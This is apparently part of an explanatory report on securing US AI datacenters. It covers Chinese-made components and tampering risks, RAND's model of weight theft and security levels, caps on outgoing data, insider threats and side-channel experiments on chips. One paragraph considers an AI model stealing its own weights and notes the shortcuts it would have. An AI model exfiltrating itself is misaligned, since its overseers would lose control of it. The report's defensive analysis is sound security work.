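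The scenario also assumes that the theft gives China both the weights and the know-how to finish the model, and that Chinese companies have enough accelerators for the remaining training.

Finally, it assumes that the US does not respond effectively. If American officials realised what had happened, they could try to sabotage the Chinese project in return, which is the situation MAIM describes. China would need to hide both the theft and the sabotage until its companies had finished, but a sudden series of failures at the leading American company, just as a Chinese rival caught up, would be very suspicious.

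China may find access the easiest of these conditions to meet. American datacenters depend on important components made in China, and Harris and Harris believe that many of these parts could carry hidden means of spying or sabotage into a site before it opens.

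## Foreign-made components as a route to sabotage and spying

China could harm American datacenters by withholding the parts it sells them, which would delay new sites and repairs, or by tampering with those parts, which might let it spy on a site or shut it down. There is little public evidence for either. Chinese transformer deliveries to the US had grown severalfold by 2025. American government laboratories examined about 30 Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions.

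### Dependence on Chinese equipment

Harris and Harris wrote that the parts most at risk depend heavily on Chinese manufacturers, and that in some cases only Chinese companies make them. Their examples include transformers, generators, uninterruptible power supplies and copper cables, but they give no market shares.

According to trade figures, the US depends heavily on China for batteries and less for transformers. S&P Global, a market data company, tracks battery imports by weight. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, covers both kinds of equipment. The Coalition campaigns for tariffs, so it has a stake in the argument. *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, from Tom's Hardware, cites Bloomberg figures.

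| Equipment | China's share of US imports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries, by weight | 66.5% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 77% a year earlier | S&P Global |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 59% in 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| All batteries | over 40% | Tom's Hardware |
| Transformers | 10%, down from 27% | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Some types of transformer and switchgear | near 30% | Tom's Hardware |

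These figures cover more than datacenter equipment. The battery shares, for example, include batteries for cars and grid storage. The 10 percent for transformers may also be too low, because some Chinese equipment may reach the US indirectly. The Coalition says the shift away from China is diversification "on paper" and points to Chinese exports to Vietnam.

Datacenters probably rely on Chinese transformers more than the national figure implies. According to Wood Mackenzie, utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier government ban, but datacenter companies have kept buying from them. Wood Mackenzie also writes that China accounts for almost all "bulk power imports" since the start of 2025, and SolarQuarter's *US Bulk Power Equipment Import Restrictions Could Deepen Transformer Supply Shortages* (2026) repeats this as a claim about all US imports. That broader claim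 can't be right if Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the biggest suppliers of high-power transformers for AI datacenters, as Tom's Hardware reports. Wood Mackenzie may have meant imports from the 24 countries affected by a new US order.

Figures for cooling and server parts are harder to find. The American Security Project names Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, liquid cooling equipment and optical transceivers, which send data through fibre-optic cables, but it doesn't give their market shares. The Coalition reports that tariffs quickly moved American purchases of finished computers away from China. Taiwan now supplies $86 billion of computing equipment. China can't withhold those machines, but a blockade or war around Taiwan could stop them from arriving.

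### Whether China is withholding parts

Harris and Harris predicted in April 2025 that waits for Chinese generators, transformers and other datacenter parts would "mysteriously" start to get longer. They pointed out that China had announced a trillion yuan of AI investment within days of OpenAI's Stargate announcement. They argued that it would be naive to expect China to supply American AI companies ahead of its own competing projects.

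Transformer shipments don't fit the prediction so far. The US imported fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data that Tom's Hardware cites. Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* reports record Chinese exports worldwide. But the US figures cover only about six months after the prediction, and a few AI companies could face longer waits even as total shipments rise.

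The evidence from battery imports is more ambiguous. S&P Global's figures imply that the weight of Chinese batteries entering the US fell by nearly a quarter in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but rose by about 40 percent between the first and second quarters, while South Korea's share of the market shrank. American tariffs could explain the earlier fall, and a government that was steadily cutting off supplies would probably not have allowed the rebound.

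A longer wait for delivery would be weak evidence of diversion by itself. Harris and Harris expect China to disguise any diversion so that buyers blame strong demand, rival bids for rush orders or shipping problems. Those explanations would be believable because world transformer supply is about 30 percent short of demand, by Wood Mackenzie's estimate.

Comparing delays would be more informative. A general shortage delays orders from suppliers in every country, and buyers can often shorten the wait by paying more. If China were withholding transformers from American AI companies, those companies would wait longer for Chinese units than for Korean ones, and longer than other foreign customers of the same Chinese factories. Offering more money wouldn't shorten the wait.

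Suppose the wait for a Chinese transformer rises from 40 weeks to 70, while the wait for a similar Korean one rises from 50 to 60. The general shortage might account for 10 of the 30 extra weeks, leaving 20 unexplained. Those 20 weeks could still have an innocent cause, such as customs checks or a factory serving domestic customers first. It would be much more suspicious if Chinese factories cancelled confirmed orders for American AI sites but kept delivering to everyone else. Published lead times, such as Linesight's, combine equipment from many countries, so they can't show whether Chinese deliveries are slowing more than others, but datacenter developers could check this against their own orders.

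The US government has since made the test harder, because American policy would now be the obvious explanation for any slowdown in Chinese deliveries. A 2026 executive order restricted imports of Chinese equipment for the bulk power system, the high-voltage part of the grid. Wood Mackenzie expects the order to worsen existing shortages and to affect datacenters most.

Withholding parts can't stop a site that is already running, but it could prolong an outage. In the earlier example of an owner without a spare, doubling the 40-week delivery time would lengthen the repair from 49 weeks to 89.

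### The chip that manages a server

Tampering is most dangerous in a part with wide access to the machines around it. Harris and Harris are particularly worried about the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small chip on a server's main board. It monitors temperature, voltage, power, memory errors and network connections, and it keeps working when the server is switched off. It can communicate directly with the board's other hardware and read the firmware, the low-level software that links the hardware to the operating system.

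A BMC works independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect an intruder in the BMC, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove one. Someone who controlled the BMCs across a site might be able to spy on its servers or disable many of them at once. Harris and Harris redacted their account of what an attacker could do, which they credit to private communication with one person, Seth Demsey.

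They report that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 percent of the world's BMC chips, and that every server in Nvidia's DGX line contains one. They expect Chinese intelligence to be targeting the company but cite no evidence that it has compromised the chips. Even if ASPEED is entirely trustworthy, its market share means that one undiscovered flaw could affect most of the servers at a site and at its competitors' sites.

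An attacker doesn't need to tamper with a BMC if its software already has a serious flaw. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed one in BMC software from AMI, an American firm that supplies several server makers. AMI released a fix that month. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal civilian agencies three weeks to deal with it.

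CISA did not say who had exploited the flaw or against whom, so the listing is not evidence of an attack on an AI datacenter. The faulty code came from an American company, so buying from American suppliers would not have kept it out.

### Alleged hidden devices in power equipment

Harris and Harris state as fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained back-door electronics. They appear to rely on a page from CBN News, a Christian broadcaster, and they name no manufacturer, inspector or date. In 2019 the US government took a Chinese-built transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for inspection, but it did not publish the findings. The claim could be true, but there is no public finding to check it against.

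The public record on inverters is better. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One of the two said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and both people feared that the devices could bypass those firewalls.

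Neither source named a manufacturer or said how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to document everything their products can do, and that this may not reflect malicious intent. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy accused critics of "distorting and smearing" China's achievements in infrastructure.

The department's laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). In two cases the communications differed from the official documentation, and the department judged both differences unintentional and not malicious. It explained that documentation often lists only the communication features that a manufacturer has activated. After a similar alarm in Denmark, a Danish trade group said that the suspicious components there had no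 link to the American reports and did not involve the solar sector.

These inspections make the original story much less alarming, but they don't rule out tampering. It is unclear whether the 30 inverters included the ones Reuters' sources described, and the published result doesn't cover batteries. The sample was also small. If one inverter in a hundred contained a malicious device, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them 74 percent of the time. A device planted only in one customer's order would be even harder to find.

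The US government restricted foreign inverters anyway. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put them on its Covered List, so new models can't get the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. The reasons quoted in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) are that inverters "could" allow such things as remote shutdown or data collection by foreign actors. They include no case in which this had happened. The rule applies to every foreign country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it is widely understood to target China.

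Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed the ban to inverters that operate in parallel with the grid and can communicate remotely. The Department of War had concluded that inverters that can't connect to the grid pose only local risks, which people on site can generally manage. The narrower ban may be sensible for protecting the grid, but a local failure at a large AI datacenter could be very expensive for its owner.

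### A capability and an attack

A remote connection makes it possible to interfere with a device. Many inverters have one for ordinary updates and maintenance, so finding one doesn't show that the manufacturer planned sabotage or that anyone has carried it out. No published account of the Chinese inverters or transformers describes an attack through a hidden device.

Hackers have attacked power and water equipment without apparent help from its manufacturers. PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters* describes a failed attack on Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025, in which hackers gained remote access to around 30 systems. The American Security Project reports that Iranian hackers broke into industrial controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and forced the system into manual operation. Datacenters use similar controllers to run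 their power and cooling.

The best public evidence that China has prepared to sabotage American infrastructure also involves hacking. CISA reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had maintained access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. It said with high confidence that they aimed to disrupt critical functions in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations.

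The hacking campaign makes it more believable that China would tamper with exports, but it also shows that China can break into systems without doing so. A manufacturer caught hiding devices in its products could lose its foreign customers, whereas a government can more easily deny a hack. Tampering would become more attractive if AI companies disconnected their most important systems from outside networks, because a compromised part might then be one of the few ways left to reach them.

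### Inspection, more suppliers or production at home

Inspection can start immediately, but it is slow and incomplete. Eight months passed between the Reuters story and pv magazine's report on a sample of about 30 inverters. A large AI site has far more parts to check. If someone had tampered with one server board in a thousand, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen boards for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, even if they recognised every bad board they saw.

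Harris and Harris don't think inspection is enough against a country that controls much of the supply chain. Security professionals told them of ways to alter parts for sabotage or surveillance, though the details are redacted. A former intelligence official went further and said that only controlling every step, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part, would guarantee safety. That standard is too demanding for any datacenter that has to open soon.

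An owner can also limit what a hidden device could do without finding it. The Department of Energy advises inverter owners to switch off communication features they don't need, analyse the firmware in detail and hire American companies for operation and maintenance. These measures also help against hackers who exploit an honest manufacturer's mistakes. PV Tech reports that some people in the industry prefer technical requirements to bans for this reason, while others consider dependence on China a serious risk even if deliberate disruption is unlikely.

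Buying from several suppliers makes an owner less vulnerable to withholding, because one country can no longer cut off every delivery. Harris and Harris recommend this for BMCs, including their firmware. The effect on tampering depends on what the attacker wants. A saboteur would find it harder to disable a whole site if its servers used four kinds of BMC. But a spy may need only one compromised server in the right place, and each additional supplier is another company the spy could infiltrate.

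New suppliers may also depend on China. According to the Coalition, China controls 99 percent of cathode production for lithium iron phosphate batteries. The cathode is a main component, so a battery made in another country could still contain Chinese materials. The buyer would still be exposed if China withheld those materials, although a communication device is harder to hide in a cathode than in a finished battery.

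Harris and Harris want to move as much production as possible to the US, which they expect to take years. For BMCs, they propose a simple American replacement that outsiders could easily audit, with government research money and purchase guarantees to create a market. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, reports that the US can't yet make enough inverters to meet its own demand. The ban therefore leaves installed inverters in place and lets companies keep selling models that the FCC has already approved.

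Even an inverter that counts as American can contain many foreign parts. One way for an inverter to qualify as domestic under the FCC's rule is to be manufactured in the US with domestic components that make up more than 65 percent of the total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Foreign components could therefore make up almost 35 percent of the cost under the current threshold, and a communication chip may account for only a small part of that share.

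Restricting Chinese equipment before other factories can replace it would immediately worsen shortages. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the US transformer market is 15 percent short in 2026, so buyers can get about 85 of every 100 transformers they want. If 5 of those 85 were Chinese, a complete ban would raise the shortage from 15 to 20 percent until other suppliers caught up. The ban would reduce the risk of tampering, but it would also cause some of the delay that Harris and Harris feared from China.

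An owner can avoid part of this conflict by buying spares of critical equipment early. A spare already in storage is safe from a later export ban, and inspectors have time to examine it before the site needs it.

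## How model weights could be stolen: RAND's threat model and the arithmetic of moving them

A spy who got into a datacenter through a compromised part would still have to reach the model's weights and move a very large file out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the framework that security researchers still use for this problem, setting out 38 ways to steal weights, five grades of attacker and five levels of security. Moving a trillion weights out would take about two hours over a gigabit connection but about 254 years at a millionth of that speed, so an owner can protect them by limiting how much data goes out. Encryption keys and research ideas are small enough to get past almost any such limit.

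### Nine categories of attack

RAND calls each way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. It sorted the 38 vectors into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the owner's machines (4 vectors)
- using stolen or guessed credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the system that controls access (4)
- getting round that system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers (5)
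- unusual access to data or networks, including side channels (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribing or pressuring staff (5)

Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors, so a company that defends only its network leaves nearly a third of them unaddressed. Extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one working route.

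RAND included an attack vector if it could find a real case of attackers using it against any digital system. Where there was no public case, it accepted testimony from several experts that attackers had used the method in secret, or a majority view that a new method would probably work. The list therefore covers attacks on computer systems in general, and a vector's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has used it to steal a frontier model.

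### How RAND estimated feasibility

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts scored the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each grade of attacker. RAND then showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person.

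RAND set each final score where expert opinion seemed to centre, rather than calculating an average. It disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible if attackers of that grade had already carried it out. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may reflect very few opinions.

A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed when the most capable attacker in the grade targets a victim with the security of an average technology company. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. A theft that requires three steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, would succeed only about 22 percent of the time. High scores therefore don't mean that a theft from a well-defended AI company would probably succeed.

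Precedents have a similar limit. Sella Nevo, who led the study, described the SolarWinds hack in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Hackers whom investigators link to Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers went further into more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had about 14 months before anyone noticed. The case is good evidence that a state can stay inside important networks for over a year, but the hackers took things like emails and documents, which are much easier to move unnoticed than a frontier model.

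RAND warns that its scores may understate the danger from states. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts are in a position to know, but outsiders can't check their claim. They also disagreed much more about states than about amateurs and criminals, especially about side channels and how many unknown software flaws a state has in reserve. The framework is therefore least certain about states, the attackers who most worried Harris and Harris.

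### Five grades of attacker and five levels of security

RAND grades an operation by its people, time, budget and existing access, and defines each security level by the grade of operation it should stop. Each budget is for one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same scale.

| Attacker grade | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to | Matching security level |
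|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateurs |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have less money and skill but more access | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders |
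| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The same government can appear in two rows. The leading countries can each run more than 100 grade-four operations a year, but only a handful of grade-five ones. An AI company that wants to keep China out therefore has to guess how badly China wants its model in order to know which grade of attack to prepare for.

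A state can also do more than a criminal group with the same budget, because it can reuse tools it has already paid for. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. This gives the government a supply of zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, each of which might cost a criminal group a great deal to find or buy.

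### What it means to meet a level

RAND defines each security level by the grade of attacker a system should be able to stop, then lists the measures that experts thought the system would need at a minimum. A company that claims to meet SL3 could mean that it has adopted the listed measures, or that it believes it could stop a criminal syndicate. A company could adopt every listed measure but implement them badly and lose its weights, or it could stop the syndicate by other means. RAND describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

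The security level also has to apply to every copy of the weights. RAND considered five settings where a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. If the company protects its training cluster to SL4 but keeps a copy on a research server at SL2, a thief can take the research copy.

A system that meets a level can still fail, because the definitions require it to stop only "most" operations of the higher grades. If an SL4 system stops 95 percent of the fourth-grade operations against it, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40 percent.

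The main way to lower an attacker's chance of success is to add independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold after all the others have failed. The SL3 list calls for two layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking each layer, they get through two layers 9 percent of the time, four layers 0.8 percent of the time and eight layers less than 0.01 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an administrator who controls six of the eight could defeat those six at once.

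RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

There is still no settled way to check an AI company's claims about its security. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked the most important remaining work in AI security. Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh. Specifications for the most demanding mock attacks came second on a separate list of cost-effective projects. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells audits and mock attacks to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look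 for signs of bias, but the firm would profit if companies followed the advice.

### The arithmetic of size

A thief can't use a model without moving most of its weights, and the time this takes is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and the owner stores each one in a byte, which is eight bits. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) per second:

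- 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The table gives the times for slower connections and smaller secrets. The written description is a single page of about 3,000 characters.

| What leaves | Size | At a gigabit per second | At a megabit per second | At a kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 254 years |
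| The same weights, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 127 years |
| A written description of a technique | 3 kilobytes | under a millisecond | 0.02 seconds | 24 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | under a millisecond | under a millisecond | a quarter of a second |

The second row shows the time if a thief rounds each weight to four bits before copying it. RAND notes that models still perform decently after such rounding. Rounding halves the time in this example, and would cut it by three-quarters if the owner stored each weight in two bytes.

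### Limits on outgoing data

An owner can slow theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving in a year to about 5 percent of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the weights.

That figure understates the risk, because a thief may not need the whole file. Many models consist of specialised parts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size. If an owner ignored this advice and set the cap at 5 percent of the full size, a thief might have enough after two years.

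A fixed data allowance can be looser than a percentage limit. One of RAND's options for SL5 is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network and allow up to 50 gigabytes to leave each month. At that rate, the half-byte copy in the table could leave in ten months, and a smaller model could leave sooner. The allowance isn't the main defence, because several people would have to approve every transfer.

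The experts disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause almost no inconvenience, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

The disruption is greatest where a model serves the public, because its answers have to leave the datacenter. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the answers a company's most powerful model sends out over its lifetime will probably total no more than a few thousand times the size of its weights. If the total were a thousand times that size, spread evenly over a year, customers would receive as much data as the weights contain about every nine hours. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 37 days to get them all out.

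Redwood Research proposes to shrink the legitimate traffic by training a second, weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, to imitate the strong one. The company puts a copy of the weak model on each side of the boundary. Because the weak model can predict much of each answer, the strong model's servers need only send corrections. If this cut the traffic to a tenth of its volume, the company could lower the cap to match, and the thief with a 1 percent share would need a year.

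*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes experiments with this idea. Some methods reproduce each answer exactly. Others save more space by changing the wording, which a customer may not want. One of these has the model shorten its answer before it is compressed.

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. RAND's higher security levels therefore also ban personal devices near the machines and require unused ports to be disabled. A cap also doesn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, since those answers leave the site legitimately.

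### Keys and the people who hold them

If a cap on the rate of outgoing data were low enough that stealing the weights would take 254 years, stealing an encryption key would still take only a quarter of a second. Slow leaks through a machine's power use or radio emissions therefore endanger keys much more than whole models.

A thief who has only the key still needs the encrypted file, which is as big as the original. The key becomes useful if the thief already has that file, perhaps from a stolen backup. A stolen administrator's credential can be worse, because it may let the thief raise the cap, so RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap at SL4, for example through cables that can't carry more data.

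Employees with permission to read the weights may not need to steal a key. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a chief executive who has 50 such employees and is 98 percent sure that any given one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance that at least one would steal the weights. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people when the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and somebody might bribe or blackmail the staff.

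His 98 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. If the true figure were 99.9 percent, the chance of at least one betrayal among 50 people would be only about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently, though a foreign agency might pressure several of them in the same way. Still, it shows why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

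Requiring two people to approve any copy would also help. With the same 50 employees, each 98 percent likely to be unwilling to steal, the chance that at least two are willing is 26 percent, and they would have to find each other. Staff could also work through software that runs the model without giving them access to the weights. RAND recommends both measures for SL3, but would still let up to 50 people handle the weights directly, on isolated machines in a room where no one can bring storage devices in or out.

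### Ideas as a target

Algorithmic insights, such as a better way to train a model, are not protected by size as weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the 2024 framework to such insights after a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six were specific to insights, including surveillance, former employees, and drawing information out of staff in conversation.

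They also found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants said that a compact idea like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or casual talk at a party. Unlike weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers, an insight is also on researchers' laptops and in their documents, messages and memories.

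As a result, several kinds of attack looked feasible even for amateurs. These attacks take little skill because they succeed mainly through staff mistakes or poor company procedures. The experts ranked human intelligence, the gathering of information through people, as the most serious threat. Many of the leaks they worried about are not theft in the ordinary sense. For example, an employee might reveal too much in a conference talk.

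Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people understand the whole. The second level limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third adds formal groups with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the groups' data. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups or work on the sensitive research remotely, and some staff might live on site.

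These measures would probably slow the research they protect, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection requires the highest levels and that these would be costly, but they disagreed on whether any company's insights are worth the disruption. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

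Whether a thief would prefer weights or insights depends on the thief's other resources. Insights are useful only to a thief with the accelerators, data and engineers to apply them, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned of this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made all their later ones more useful. A country with its own AI industry might therefore prefer insights, while a terrorist group could do little with them.

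Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers the same thing. Stolen weights also soon fall behind the newest models, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this does little to reduce the risk of misuse. A model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

### Theft without sabotage, and attackers that use AI

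RAND deliberately excluded attempts to damage a model or stop it from running. A $20,000 operation, as in the Gladstone claim, would fall in the third level of attacker, but the framework does not rate attacks that destroy a component. Some of its security measures, such as guards and supplier checks, would also hinder a saboteur, but others do not protect the equipment that keeps a site running.

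The feasibility scores also date from before AI models could find serious software flaws themselves. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) said the precise capabilities and timing of AI-enabled cyberattacks were unknown, but governments should expect malicious actors to use them. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues described AI's growing ability to help attackers find flaws and launch attacks on a larger scale.

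This damages some parts of the framework more than others. The grades describe an operation's strength, so a lone hacker whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals now belongs in the third grade instead of the second. The security level matched to each grade may still be about right, but more people can reach the higher grades, so a company that was content with SL2 may need SL3. The scores for finding software flaws are probably the most outdated, while those for bribery or burglary may need little change. Defenders can also use AI, for example to write safer code, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

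An AI model could also steal its own weights. Gekker and colleagues list attacks by an AI system on the computers that run it among the risks that researchers should study, and the participants ranked research on such attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness. The model would already be running on the machines that hold its weights, so it could skip much of what an outside attacker has to do. It would still have to move a terabyte of data, and a hardware cap would slow it down as much as it would a human thief.

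## Laboratory experiments on reading secrets from hardware and network traffic

A cap on outgoing data covers only the network connection. A working chip also gives off radio waves, and its power use varies slightly with what it computes. Researchers have used such signals to work out the structure of AI models from several metres away and, with a probe on the chip, to recover a few hundred weights. Nobody has publicly recovered a frontier model this way. Two other kinds of experiment came closer to a practical threat. In one, a device costing under $1,000 defeated the encryption that hides a server's data from its operator. In the other, researchers used the size and timing of encrypted messages to infer what people were asking chatbots about.

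### Model structure from a few metres away

TEMPEST is the government name for spying through unintended emissions and for the standards that guard against it. The easiest thing to learn about a model this way is its structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Each type of layer produces a different pattern of chip activity, so an eavesdropper can recognise it without knowing any of its weights.

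Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) built ModelSpy, a system that picks up a GPU's emissions with an antenna. The antenna fits in a bag and works from up to six metres away, even through walls, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that ModelSpy reconstructed a model's layer structure with 97.6 percent accuracy at best.

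In an earlier experiment that needed closer access, researchers at NC State University placed a probe on top of a TPU, an AI chip designed by Google, and identified the structure of the model running on it by comparing signals. An attacker would need a second device with the same specifications and physical access to the chip while it was running the model.

An attacker who steals a model's structure still lacks its weights. The structure could be valuable if the design is secret, since it might contain some of the algorithmic insights that RAND's experts wanted to protect. Knowing the structure also makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the model, which is the use Xiao and colleagues had in mind.

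Eavesdropping with an antenna would probably be harder in a frontier datacenter. The accelerators in a rack often run pieces of the same model together, so an antenna six metres away would pick up signals from many chips at once.

### Weights from a probe on the chip

Recovering weights takes far more measurement. The attacker records the chip's emissions while the chip processes known inputs, then checks which guess at a weight best fits the recordings. A single recording, called a trace, is too noisy to show which guess is right, so the attacker needs thousands or millions of them.

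*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a 2025 experiment called BarraCUDA. The experiment targeted Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The attacker needed physical access, knowledge of the model's structure and the ability to choose its inputs. Recording about 15 million traces took ten days.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much faster attack, which needed at most a few hundred thousand traces to recover a weight on a more recent Jetson board. Unlike BarraCUDA, it also targeted the specialised circuits that large models use for most of their arithmetic. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, but a model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many.

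Horvath and colleagues then tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. With an antenna a metre away, behind glass, they tried to identify three individual weights. For each one, they assumed they already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Some information about weights therefore leaks at least a metre, but they write that exploiting it is "not yet practical". They report no response from Nvidia. They say metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance.

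Many companies adapt an openly released model by training a small set of additional weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief who has the open model needs to steal only those additional weights. This shortcut doesn't work against a frontier developer that keeps all of its weights secret.

### Why whole models are harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) is the most sceptical study of these attacks, and it shares three authors with *Kraken*. Earlier attacks had recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layers, so the researchers asked whether anyone could recover a complete trained network. They simulated an attacker who receives the signal without noise, an advantage no real attacker has, and compared the results with a simulation of the same kind of attack on AES, a standard encryption method.

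| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | counted as 1 | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 21 | more than 200,000 |

These trace counts are for copies of the three image classifiers that work about as well as the originals, and exact copies need far more traces.

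Encryption is easier to attack than a neural network because it scrambles data thoroughly, so a wrong guess at part of the key soon produces predictions that don't fit. A neural network gradually discards detail, so the data in its later layers varies less and right and wrong guesses are harder to tell apart. Rounding makes them harder still to distinguish, because two different weights can lead to the same rounded sum.

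The attack worked much less well with realistic noise. Qaiss and colleagues matched the noise to the BarraCUDA measurements and gave the simulated attacker 12.24 million traces of a trained image classifier. The attack recovered the exact values of 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent, or about five of 288, in the second.

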